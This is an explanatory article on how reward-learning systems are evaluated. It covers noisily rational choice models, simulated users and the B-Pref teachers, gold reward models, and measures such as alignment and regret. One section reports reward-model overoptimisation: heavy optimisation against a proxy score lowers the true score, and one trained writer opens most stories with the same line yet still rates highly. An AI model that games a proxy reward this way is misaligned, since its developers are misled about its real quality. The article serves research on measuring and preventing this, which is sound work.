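# Evaluating reward-learning systems with simulated users and with user studies

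## Reward learning and the two questions an evaluation can ask

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning concerned with inferring what a person wants a machine to do from that person's actions. The person may answer questions, choose between options or demonstrate a task. An algorithm uses this evidence to estimate a reward function, which scores each possible behaviour of the machine, with higher scores for behaviour the person wants more. A robot can then search for the behaviour with the highest score.

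Engineers can also write the reward function by hand, but Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, point out that hand-written reward functions often miss something that becomes important in a new situation. They add that the end user, not the designer, should choose what a robot optimises. Users differ, so the system has to learn from each of them.

### Features, weights and trajectories

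Take a passenger in an autonomous car who cares about two things, speed and distance from other cars. Each of these is a feature, meaning a quantity that a computer can calculate from the car's motion. The reward function multiplies each feature by a weight, which expresses how much the passenger cares about it, and adds the results:

R = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance

A reward function assigns a reward to a trajectory, which is one complete stretch of behaviour, such as the car's path over several seconds. A trajectory is a sequence of states (where the car is and how it is moving) and actions (steering, braking, accelerating), and in the simplest case its features are totals over the whole sequence. Suppose that in trajectory A the car overtakes a lorry, scoring 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for distance, while in trajectory B it stays behind the lorry and scores 0.5 and 0.8. A passenger with weights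 (0.8, 0.2) gives A a reward of 0.78 and B a reward of 0.56, and so prefers to overtake. For a passenger with weights (0.3, 0.7), the rewards are 0.48 and 0.71, and the car should stay behind the lorry. The two passengers differ only in their weights, so learning a person's reward function means estimating those weights.

This works only if the designers have picked the right features beforehand. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) take the features as given. Their driving simulation has four: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading and the minimum distance to other vehicles. Basu and colleagues use seven for a similar task, including a preference for the right-hand lane. If a passenger cares about something on neither list, such as the view, no choice of weights can represent it.

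### Learning from comparisons

A person can convey the weights by demonstrating the task. This is awkward with a robot arm because the person has to coordinate many joints at once, so much of the field relies on comparison queries instead. In a comparison query, the person sees two trajectories, often from the same starting point, and chooses the better one. Choosing is easier than demonstrating, but it conveys much less information, at most one bit per query, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so the system needs many comparisons.

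People also answer inconsistently, especially when the options are close. Reward-learning systems allow for this with a choice model, a formula for the probability of each answer given a reward function. The usual one describes a "noisily rational" person:

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

Here P(A) is the probability that the person picks trajectory A, and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the errors disappear. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With β = 1, the person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time when the difference is 1, but only 52% of the time when it is 0.1. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

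β depends on the questions as well as the person. Basu and colleagues estimated it from a few real users in a pilot study, using one driving task. The average was 1.6 when users only compared pairs. When the system also asked which feature was responsible for the preference, the average β for the comparisons rose to 5.65. The researchers suggest that their algorithm had chosen pairs that differed in only a few features and were easier to tell apart, though most users also thought the extra question had helped them compare.

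The type of feedback people give also matters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a test in which seven people gave both comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world with slippery controls. Fitting β to their data, rather than assuming β = 1, improved learning from the demonstrations. It made less difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost without error.

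The choice model runs from a reward function to an answer. To learn, a system has to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does this. The system holds a probability for every candidate set of weights. After each answer it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that the total is 1:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer | w, query)

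In a small example, two hypotheses about the passenger are equally likely at the start. Under the first, the weights are (1, 0), so only speed counts. Under the second, they are (0, 1), so only distance counts. The query compares option A, with features (1, 0), to option B, with features (0, 1), and β = 1. If only speed counts, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, so the probability of the answer "A" is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. If only distance counts, the rewards swap and the probability is about 0.27.

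Now the passenger answers "A". The products are 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.365 and 0.50 × 0.27 = 0.135, which add up to 0.50. Dividing the first product by this total raises the probability that the passenger cares only about speed from 0.50 to 0.73. A second "A" to a similar query would raise it to 0.88, and a "B" would return it to 0.50. If the system had assumed an infinite β, the first answer would have raised the probability to 1, and an accidental answer would have permanently ruled out the passenger's true preference.

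Real systems do the same with weights that can take any value, usually by keeping a sample of candidate weight vectors and redrawing it as answers come in. Most also use the current probabilities to choose each query, a practice called active learning.

### Two questions about the result

Evaluating a reward-learning system involves two different questions. The first is whether the system recovered the reward that produced the answers, which is measured by how close the learned reward is to the true one. The second is whether the person found teaching the system acceptable, including how the experience felt, how much effort it took, and whether they would be willing to use the system again.

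The two are connected, since a question that is hard to answer tends to get a wrong answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot whose preferred speed could lie anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A robot that uses the common method of choosing queries that split the remaining possibilities in half might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can see that difference, even though the question is optimal in theory. The researchers switched to a method that also penalises queries the person would be unsure how to answer. Participants found the new questions easier in all three test environments, and in the two environments where they judged the outcome, they preferred the behaviour learned from the new questions.

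This does not always hold, so one measurement cannot always stand in for the other. In a later experiment, Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations alone and one that learned from a single demonstration followed by 15 comparison queries. Participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and the difference was significant. The demonstration-only robot often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it never reached for the goal.

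Yet participants did not rate the better system as significantly easier to train (p = 0.297), even though many of them had struggled with the controls for the demonstrations. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the computer to generate each query, which adds up to more than eleven minutes over 15 queries. As far as its users could judge, the system learned well, but it was tedious to teach. Most still said they would choose it over the alternative for a similar task, so a study needs to measure tedium and willingness to use the system separately.

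The opposite case is a system that is easy to use but learns the wrong thing. For example, a car could learn its passenger's preferences by recording how that person drives, without asking questions or taking extra time. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated route. At a later session, they rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the way they drove. A system could therefore fit such a person's driving perfectly and still learn the wrong reward for them as a passenger.

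The participants would also have been poor judges of the error. On each task, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify which style that was. The study used a simulator and trained no learner. It also offered only four styles, so it could find the best of those but not the style each person would have wanted most. Still, the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven means we can't assume that an effortless method is faithful to what they want.

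Teachers can misjudge a learner even when they are paying attention to it. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a robot simple concepts, such as "house", defined as a pink triangle on top of a square. The robot was learning categories rather than rewards, but the teaching problem is similar. The experimenters told the teachers to continue until they were satisfied that the robot had learned the concept, or until it seemed to have stopped making progress. When the robot asked no questions, only six of the 24 conveyed the concept precisely, and on average the teachers overestimated what it had learned.

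A robot that asked a question after every example learned more accurately, but some teachers complained of being bombarded. People still preferred the versions that asked questions to the silent one, so asking more questions does not necessarily make teachers less happy.

Recent studies tend to separate the two questions from the start. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a 12-participant study with two hypotheses about reward recovery and four about the participants' experience, including whether explanations make queries easier to answer and whether people prefer to have them. In *CRED* (2026), a study of robots that move over a tabletop or navigate outdoors, the researchers compared the learned rewards with a reference reward and separately asked participants about their workload and how easy the trajectories were to compare.

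### Why reward recovery invites simulation

In principle, researchers can find out how tiring a system is to teach by asking the people who taught it. Reward recovery is harder to measure because it requires comparing the learned weights with the person's true weights. Researchers can read the learned weights from the computer's memory, but they cannot inspect the true ones, and a person may not have such definite weights at all. A passenger cannot report that speed counts for 0.3 and distance for 0.7, and the driving study suggests that even a rougher self-description ("I want it to drive like me") can be mistaken.

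Basu and colleagues faced this problem in their study of feature questions, in which ten participants each trained one reward with plain comparisons and another with comparisons plus feature questions. The participants' true reward was "internal to them", so the researchers could not calculate how far either learned reward was from it. Instead, they showed each person two trajectories in each of ten new driving situations, one from each learned reward, and asked which was better. Participants chose the trajectory from the reward trained with feature questions 74% of the time. This is good evidence that adding feature questions worked better for these people, but it doesn't measure how far the resulting reward still was from what they wanted. The participants' ratings of each trajectory give some indication of whether both were bad.

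A simulated user removes this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the weights that define the ground-truth reward. The experimenter then writes a program that answers comparison queries according to those weights. The program can follow the choice model, including its errors, or act as an oracle user, which never errs. In the small example above, an experimenter who had chosen the weights (1, 0) would know that the change from 0.50 to 0.73 was towards the truth. According to Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, the field's usual reason for using simulated users is that developing a reward-learning algorithm requires experiments with a known reward function, and real users' reward functions are generally unknown.

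Simulations are also easy to repeat. To test their method with users who make mistakes, Basu and colleagues ran each of 20 sets of true weights 100 times for each type of question. This gave them 2,000 simulated teachers per method, compared with ten people in the laboratory.

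## Simulated users whose true reward is known

Experiments with simulated users follow much the same steps, whatever the algorithm under test.

1. The experimenter draws a set of ground-truth rewards, for example 20 weight vectors. Each vector stands for one user.
2. The learning system starts without any knowledge of the first user's weights and chooses a comparison query.
3. A program calculates the true reward of both trajectories and uses a choice model to turn the two numbers into an answer.
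4. The system updates its estimate of the weights.
5. The experimenter scores the new estimate against the true weights. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the system has used up its budget of queries.
6. The experimenter repeats the run with other random seeds (the starting numbers for the computer's random draws), then moves on to the next user.
7. Every competing method goes through the same steps with the same users, and the experimenter compares the methods at equal numbers of queries.

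The score in step 5 can be, for instance, the alignment between the learned and true weights or the regret from acting on the learned weights. Scoring after every query matters because two methods can reach the same result after 40 queries even though one had nearly reached it after ten.

Repeated runs average out luck. In the earlier example of the passenger who cares only about speed, each answer has a 27% chance of being wrong when β = 1, so the first two answers are both wrong in about 7% of runs. Even a good method will look bad in those runs. Giving every method the same users also makes the comparison fairer, since some rewards are harder to learn.

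Comparing methods at equal numbers of queries assumes that all queries take the same time and effort. A simulated user answers instantly and does not get bored, so this comparison does not penalize a method that takes 45 seconds to compute each query.

### The choice of users and situations

A simulation's result is an average over the users the experimenter happened to draw. If the reward weights can point in any direction, some simulated passengers will have rewards that favor driving into other cars. Basu and colleagues rejected such reward functions when preparing their queries. Excluding them is sensible, but it can make learning easier, because a system that excludes the same rewards has fewer candidates to tell apart.

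The balance between the weights also affects how often a simulated passenger answers wrongly. In the earlier choice between overtaking the lorry and staying behind it, a passenger with weights (1, 0) and β = 5 correctly chooses to overtake 88% of the time. For a passenger with weights (0.55, 0.45), the two rewards are almost equal, so the passenger chooses each option about half the time. If the draw contains many such passengers, more of the answers to this query will be wrong, and a method that handles wrong answers poorly will do worse.

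In most of these simulations, the true reward is built from the same features that the learner uses, so some choice of weights is exactly right. This leaves out users who care about something the features don't capture, such as a passenger who cares about the view. An experimenter can simulate such a user by adding a feature to the true reward and hiding it from the learner.

When the score depends on behaviour, the choice of test situations affects the result. A car that has learned the wrong weight for distance from other cars still drives perfectly on an empty road, and the error shows only in traffic. The situations in the queries matter too, because the system cannot learn how much a passenger cares about distance from other cars by asking about an empty road. Basu and colleagues used 40 driving situations for their queries, each with another car in it.

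### Oracle users and users who make errors

An oracle user always chooses the trajectory with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Basu and colleagues, for example, call their error-free simulated passengers "oracle users". In the choice model, an oracle is the limiting case in which β is infinite. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference))

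where the difference is the gap between the two true rewards. For a difference of 0.5 and β = 1, exp(−0.5) is 0.61, and 1 / 1.61 gives 0.62.

| Difference in true reward | β = 1 | β = 5 | β infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 |

On average, a user with β = 1 gives seven or eight wrong answers over 20 queries with a difference of 0.5, and a user with β = 5 gives one or two.

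An oracle is a good first test, because if a system can't learn from perfect answers, the fault is in the system. But an oracle also answers questions that no person could, such as the earlier one about 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, so testing with an oracle favours methods that ask such questions. The bottom row of the table shows that when β = 5, the answer to a very close comparison gives little information.

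### The noise in the answers and the noise the learner assumes

A simulation uses two values of β, one in the program that answers the queries and one in the formula that the learner uses to interpret the answers. Basu and colleagues write them as β_s, for simulation, and β_m, for model. If the two are equal, the simulation is matched, and the learner gives each answer the right weight. If β_m is higher than β_s, the learner gives the answers too much weight, and if it is lower, the learner gives them too little and wastes information.

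In the example with two hypotheses, the passenger cares only about speed, so "A" is the correct answer to every query. Each "A" multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by exp(β_m), and each "B" divides them by the same amount. If β_s = 1, seven correct answers out of ten is typical. The table gives the probability that different learners assign to the truth after those ten answers, and after an unlucky start of two wrong answers.

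| Learner's assumed β | After seven "A" and three "B" | After two "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 (matched) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.00005 |

The overconfident learner looks best after ten answers, but after the unlucky start it has all but ruled out the truth.

In this small example, the mismatch changes only the learner's confidence, since the learner always favours the hypothesis that more answers support. In larger problems, it can also change what the system learns. An active learner that is too confident stops asking about things it has got wrong. However, a learner that can scale its weights freely can compensate for some of the mismatch.

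Basu and colleagues tested what happens when the learner wrongly assumes how accurately users answer its feature questions. The learner always assumed β = 2.5, while the simulated users ranged from random to perfect. Performance changed gradually between the level of plain comparisons and the level reached with oracle users, so the wrong assumption did not cause a sharp drop in this case.

A more accurate model of the user does not always help. In another of their simulations, letting users answer "I don't know" to a feature question raised the probability that the learner assigned to the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. When the researchers also built this behavior into the learner's model of the user, the probability fell to 0.003. They had expected an improvement, and suspect that the model interfered with how the system chose its queries. The test used only one true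 reward, so the result may not hold for others.

A matched simulation usually tests a method under favourable conditions, because nobody knows β in advance for real people. Varying β_s while holding β_m fixed better shows how much the method depends on a good guess of β.

### The six teachers of B-Pref

A single β describes only errors that are common when the options are close and rare when they are far apart. People also forget the start of a clip, press the wrong button or refuse to choose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard set of simulated users, or "teachers", that reproduce several of these behaviors.

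B-Pref is a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a reward from comparisons while learning how to behave. The reward is usually a neural network instead of a short list of weights. The teacher compares two short clips of behaviour, whose total true rewards are G₀ and G₁.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free ("Oracle") | Choose the clip with the higher total | β infinite |
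| Stochastic ("Stoc") | Choose clip 0 with probability exp(βG₀) / (exp(βG₀) + exp(βG₁)) | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Choose the clip with the higher weighted total, Σ γ^(H−t) r_t | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping ("Skip") | Give no answer if both totals are below δ_skip | Threshold adapts |
| Mistaken ("Mistake") | Choose as the error-free teacher does, then reverse the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Indifferent ("Equal") | Answer "equally good" if the totals differ by less than δ_equal | Threshold adapts |

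In the myopic teacher's formula, r_t is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. The last step has a weight of 1, and each earlier step has 10% less weight than the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has almost none.

The thresholds for skipping and indifference are a tenth of the average true reward that the robot currently earns over the length of a clip. If it earns 400 over 1,000 steps, it earns an average of 20 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2. As the robot improves, the skipping teacher rejects clips that it would have accepted earlier.

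The stochastic teacher is wrong more often when the totals are close. It errs 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses both teachers, points out that the mistaken teacher therefore gives answers that no reward function can explain.

Lee and colleagues changed one habit of the simulated user at a time to see the effect of each. They used two tasks in which a simulated robot walks and two in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Each task has one true reward, written by the task's designers, so B-Pref doesn't sample users with different preferences. The ten runs per condition show how much the results vary by chance, but not how much they would vary between such users.

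The researchers compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. Both alternate between fitting a reward to the teacher's answers and training the robot to earn that reward. PrefPPO learns only from the robot's recent behaviour, whereas PEBBLE keeps all the earlier behaviour and recalculates its reward whenever the learned reward changes. The researchers scored the walking tasks by dividing the true reward the robot earned by the true reward earned by a robot trained directly on it. They scored the arm tasks by success rate. PEBBLE's query limits ranged from 500 to 2,000 for walking and went up to 20,000 for the arm, far more than the 15 or 20 queries that participants answered in the robotics studies described earlier.

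PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tests, especially with the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the error-free, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. Softening the labels during training, a common remedy for wrong data, made little difference.

Both algorithms interpret answers from every teacher with the standard choice model at β = 1. Only the stochastic teacher matches this assumption, yet it was one of the two that caused the most trouble. A correct noise model keeps the learner from giving the answers too much weight, but it can't recover the information lost to wrong answers.

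On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the error-free one. One possible reason is that an error-free teacher has to choose one clip even when the two are almost equally good, and the learner then treats a trivial difference as a real preference. Answering "equally good" is more informative in that case. So an oracle does not always give the best result a method can achieve, even though its answers are never wrong.

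Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare ways of choosing queries. With the four-legged robot, asking about pairs for which the learner's prediction was most uncertain worked better than choosing pairs at random, but choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did not.

### What B-Pref's successors use

Earlier work had mostly relied on perfect teachers. After B-Pref, testing with deliberately flawed ones became common, although researchers often use only some of B-Pref's teachers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) focused on the teacher that makes mistakes because it had done the most damage. The algorithm compares each answer with the current reward model's prediction, discards answers that disagree too much, and reverses those that disagree most. With this filter, it learned much better from noisy answers than earlier methods had.

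Recent benchmarks combine the older simulated teachers or change how they make errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses many simulated users with different reward weights, which brings back the variety of preferences that B-Pref lacks. For each answer, the program picks one of five B-Pref habits at random. There are two noise levels, one changing 16% of the answers and the other 28%.

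How noisy a simulated teacher is at a given β depends on the scale of the reward, so β = 1 can describe a careless teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9, which makes the noise level comparable between tasks.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) challenge B-Pref's mistaken teacher most directly, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that people's errors depend on what the clips look like, so a teacher that errs at the same rate on every pair is unrealistic. In one of their teachers, errors become more likely as the two clips become more similar. In another, errors depend on how much the clips differ in the forces at the robot's joints, because violent movements are hard to judge.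 A third gives wrong answers to the pairs about which the learner's reward model is least certain. Li and colleagues tested these teachers on simulated walking and running robots, with between 10% and 40% of answers wrong.

RIME's performance dropped sharply in some settings, and algorithms without any filter did better in most settings. This makes sense because the filter looks for answers that contradict the prediction, and a wrong answer to a close question is harder to spot this way than a wrong answer to an easy one. With the walking robot, however, RIME coped better with errors linked to joint forces than with evenly spread ones.

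The teacher that targets uncertain pairs is always wrong about them, whereas a confused person would guess and be right about half the time. Its errors also depend on the learner's state, which a real user cannot see. The study is more convincing as evidence about the tests than about people. The ranking of two algorithms can depend on which kind of error the experimenter simulates, so success with one flawed teacher is weak evidence of robustness in general.

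### Gold reward models and simulated annotators

Developers commonly train a reward model on people's comparisons of written answers, then tune a language model to produce answers that score highly. These people are harder to simulate because nobody can write down the true reward for an answer as a weighted sum of a few features. Researchers therefore use another language model as a stand-in for the true reward.

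In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The researchers simulated an oracle user by marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, and then selected or tuned answers to score highly on the proxy. Throughout, they could check the gold scores of the resulting answers.

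The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely. In the driving simulations, by contrast, the learner can usually represent the true reward exactly.

As Gao and colleagues optimised harder for the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation. One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method the gold score follows a simple curve:

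gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and a and b are constants for a given proxy. The score peaks at d = a / (2b), and further selection lowers it. The constant b was smaller for larger proxies, so they allowed more selection before the score fell. The researchers derived the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, then checked it with up to 60,000. Collecting enough human judgements to fit such curves would have been very expensive.

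The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they really want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a gold model would be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person would be.

A cheaper option is to prompt an existing language model to act as an annotator. It gives preferences but no underlying score, so researchers have to evaluate the trained system with more comparisons. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 such annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their answers at random during training. Annotating 1,000 pairs cost $6, compared with $300 for people. Before the random reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another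 person did (66%).

The simulation needed the random errors to reproduce an effect seen with human annotators, where tuning the language model for too long made it worse. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well but was far more consistent, and using it produced no such decline. A simulation that agreed with people on individual answers could therefore still have led a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that more tuning was always better.

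Although the noisy annotators were more realistic and better for studying training methods, they produced a worse system. When people compared each finished system with the same competitor, the one trained with the noisy annotators won 43% of comparisons, and the one trained with the consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50%.

Researchers still use gold models in 2026, but interpret the results more cautiously. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. Its predictions matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller models to imitate its judgements. Some of these smaller models generated written reasoning before choosing, and others answered directly.

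The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than the direct-answer judges did at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the direct-answer judges produced the writer with the higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons was therefore a poor guide to which judge would be more useful in training, where the stories keep changing.

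It is less clear that the winning stories were better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer trained with a direct-answer judge opened with the same line, despite their high ratings. The researchers also had a different, larger language model compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the stories from writers trained with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ratings. The gold model is itself a direct-answer judge from the same family as the smaller ones, so some of the smaller direct-answer judges' advantage may come from sharing its biases.

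## Measures of how well a reward has been recovered

At the end of a simulated run, the experimenter compares the learned reward function with the true one. Two reward functions can give completely different numbers and still favour the same behaviour in every situation, so checking whether they are identical would be too strict. A useful measure has to ignore such differences while still detecting the ones that matter.

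### Why different rewards can be equally right

Suppose a passenger's true weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the system learns (8, 2). Every learned reward is ten times too large, but the car makes the same choices, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which trajectory has the highest reward. Comparison queries can't determine the scale, because larger weights have the same effect in the choice model as a larger β.

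The other harmless change is potential-based shaping. It applies when the robot earns reward step by step. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward of one transition, in which the robot starts in state s, takes action a and arrives in state s′. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Engineers often add shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot some reward for every step towards a distant goal.

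For example, a delivery robot can go from A to its goal G through either B or C. The potentials are 0 at A, 5 at B, −2 at C and 0 at G, with γ = 1.

| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| B to G | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| A to C | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| C to G | −1 | +2 | 1 |

The shaped rewards differ greatly from the true ones, and two have the opposite sign, but the route through B still totals −2 and the route through C still totals −4. The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Over T steps, the shaping adds only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The robot can't change its starting state s₀, and when γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer.

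Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two reward functions equivalent if rescaling by a positive number and adding potential-based shaping turns one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best behaviour wherever the robot starts and whatever the physics of its environment. This rests on a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who also showed that any other added term changes the best behaviour for some reward and some environment.

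Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. They call the reward in such cases "partially identifiable", and their analysis covers both demonstrations and trajectory comparisons. For example, if two clips in a comparison have the same length and share their first and last states, shaping adds the same amount to each clip's total reward. The choice model depends only on the difference between the totals, so no number of such queries could reveal the potential.

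Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person can have several possible reasons for doing the same thing. This ambiguity matters when an engineer wants the reward to describe the person's preferences, but an engineer who only wants a robot to imitate the person can accept the wrong reason.

When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, shaping is rarely a problem, because the term that shaping adds would also have to be a weighted sum of those features. A measure then mainly needs to ignore differences in scale. Neural network rewards are not restricted in this way, so measures for them must also account for shaping.

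### Probability placed on the true weights

A system that keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights allows a very direct score, the probability of the true weights given the answers so far:

score = P(w_true | answers)

Basu and colleagues used the probability that the system assigns to the true weight vector as a score in their simulations of "I don't know" answers. This score is hard to interpret without the number of candidates. If the system starts with 100 equally likely weight vectors, the true one has an initial probability of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for 1,000 vectors. When the weights can take any value, each exact vector has a probability of zero, so the experimenter has to use a finite list of candidates or a probability density instead.

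The score doesn't measure how close a learner's wrong guesses are to the true weights. If two learners each place a probability of 0.2 on the true weights (0.5, 0.5), they get the same score even if one places the remaining 0.8 on (0.45, 0.55) and the other places it on (0, 1). The first learner is almost right, but the second will probably ignore speed.

The score can also be misleadingly high for an overconfident learner. The one described earlier looked best after ten answers but nearly ruled out the truth after an unlucky start. Averaging the logarithm of the probability over many runs reveals such failures, because after the unlucky start the logarithm is about −10 for the overconfident learner and only about −2 for the matched one.

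### Alignment and squared weight error

Most robotics studies reduce the learner's beliefs to a single estimate w′, such as the average of its candidate weight vectors, and measure how close it is to the true weights w. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Alignment is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The mean squared weight error compares the entries directly:

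squared weight error = (1/n) × Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)²

where n is the number of features. For the learned weights (8, 2) and true weights (0.8, 0.2), alignment is a perfect 1 while the squared error is 27.5, so experimenters who use squared error should first scale both vectors to the same length.

High alignment can be easy to get when all weights are positive. A system that asks no questions and guesses (0.5, 0.5) already has an alignment of 0.86 with the passenger whose weights are (0.8, 0.2). An alignment of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, so it helps to report the score of an uninformed guess next to it.

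Both measures also change with the units of the features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), where the second feature is a distance in metres, and the learner misses distance and estimates (1, 0). The alignment is 0.71. If distance is in centimetres instead, the true weights for the same preferences are (1, 0.01), and the alignment of the same estimate rises to 0.99995, although the car drives no better. Dividing each feature by its typical spread across trajectories avoids the worst of this problem.

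### Relative reward and regret

Neither alignment nor squared error depends on what the robot does with its weights. To score behaviour, the experimenter runs the planner, the program that searches for the best trajectory, once with the learned weights and once with the true weights. The true reward function then scores both results:

relative reward = R(T_learned, w) / R(T_true, w)

regret = R(T_true, w) − R(T_learned, w)

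T_learned is the best trajectory under the learned weights, and T_true is the best under the true weights. A perfect result has a relative reward of 1 and a regret of 0. If the rewards are negative, the experimenter inverts the fraction, and if the rewards can have either sign, the experimenter normalises them first. Regret is measured in the units of the true reward, so doubling the true weights doubles the regret without changing the behaviour. Some studies avoid this by reporting relative regret, which is 1 minus the relative reward.

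An error that doesn't change the chosen trajectory has no effect on these measures. In the earlier scene with the lorry, a passenger with weights (0.6, 0.4) gives overtaking a reward of 0.66 and staying behind a reward of 0.62. If the system learns (1, 0), it overtakes and its regret is zero, even though it gives no weight to distance from other cars. If the weights add up to 1, every estimate with a weight above 0.56 on speed gets a perfect score in this scene.

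Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that as the learned weights change gradually, the true reward that the robot collects tends to stay level for a while and then jump. For instance, when a robot plans a path around an obstacle, many weights lead to the same tight detour. The planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length becomes high enough.

### When alignment and regret disagree

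Wilde and Alonso-Mora compare the two families of measures in a small example, in which a robot moves at constant speed and chooses how sharply to turn. The example has two scenes with different goal locations. The reward has two features, the length of the path and its jerkiness, which represents discomfort or risk. Both lower the reward, so all rewards are negative and values closer to zero are better. The user's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates differ from them by the same amount in opposite directions.

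| Weights | Alignment | True reward, scene 1 | Regret, scene 1 | True reward, scene 2 | Regret, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

Alignment and squared error do not distinguish the two estimates; the squared error is 0.01 for both. In scene 1, however, B has more than six times the regret of A, so an experimenter who tested only in that scene would choose A. But in scene 2, B drives perfectly and A does not.

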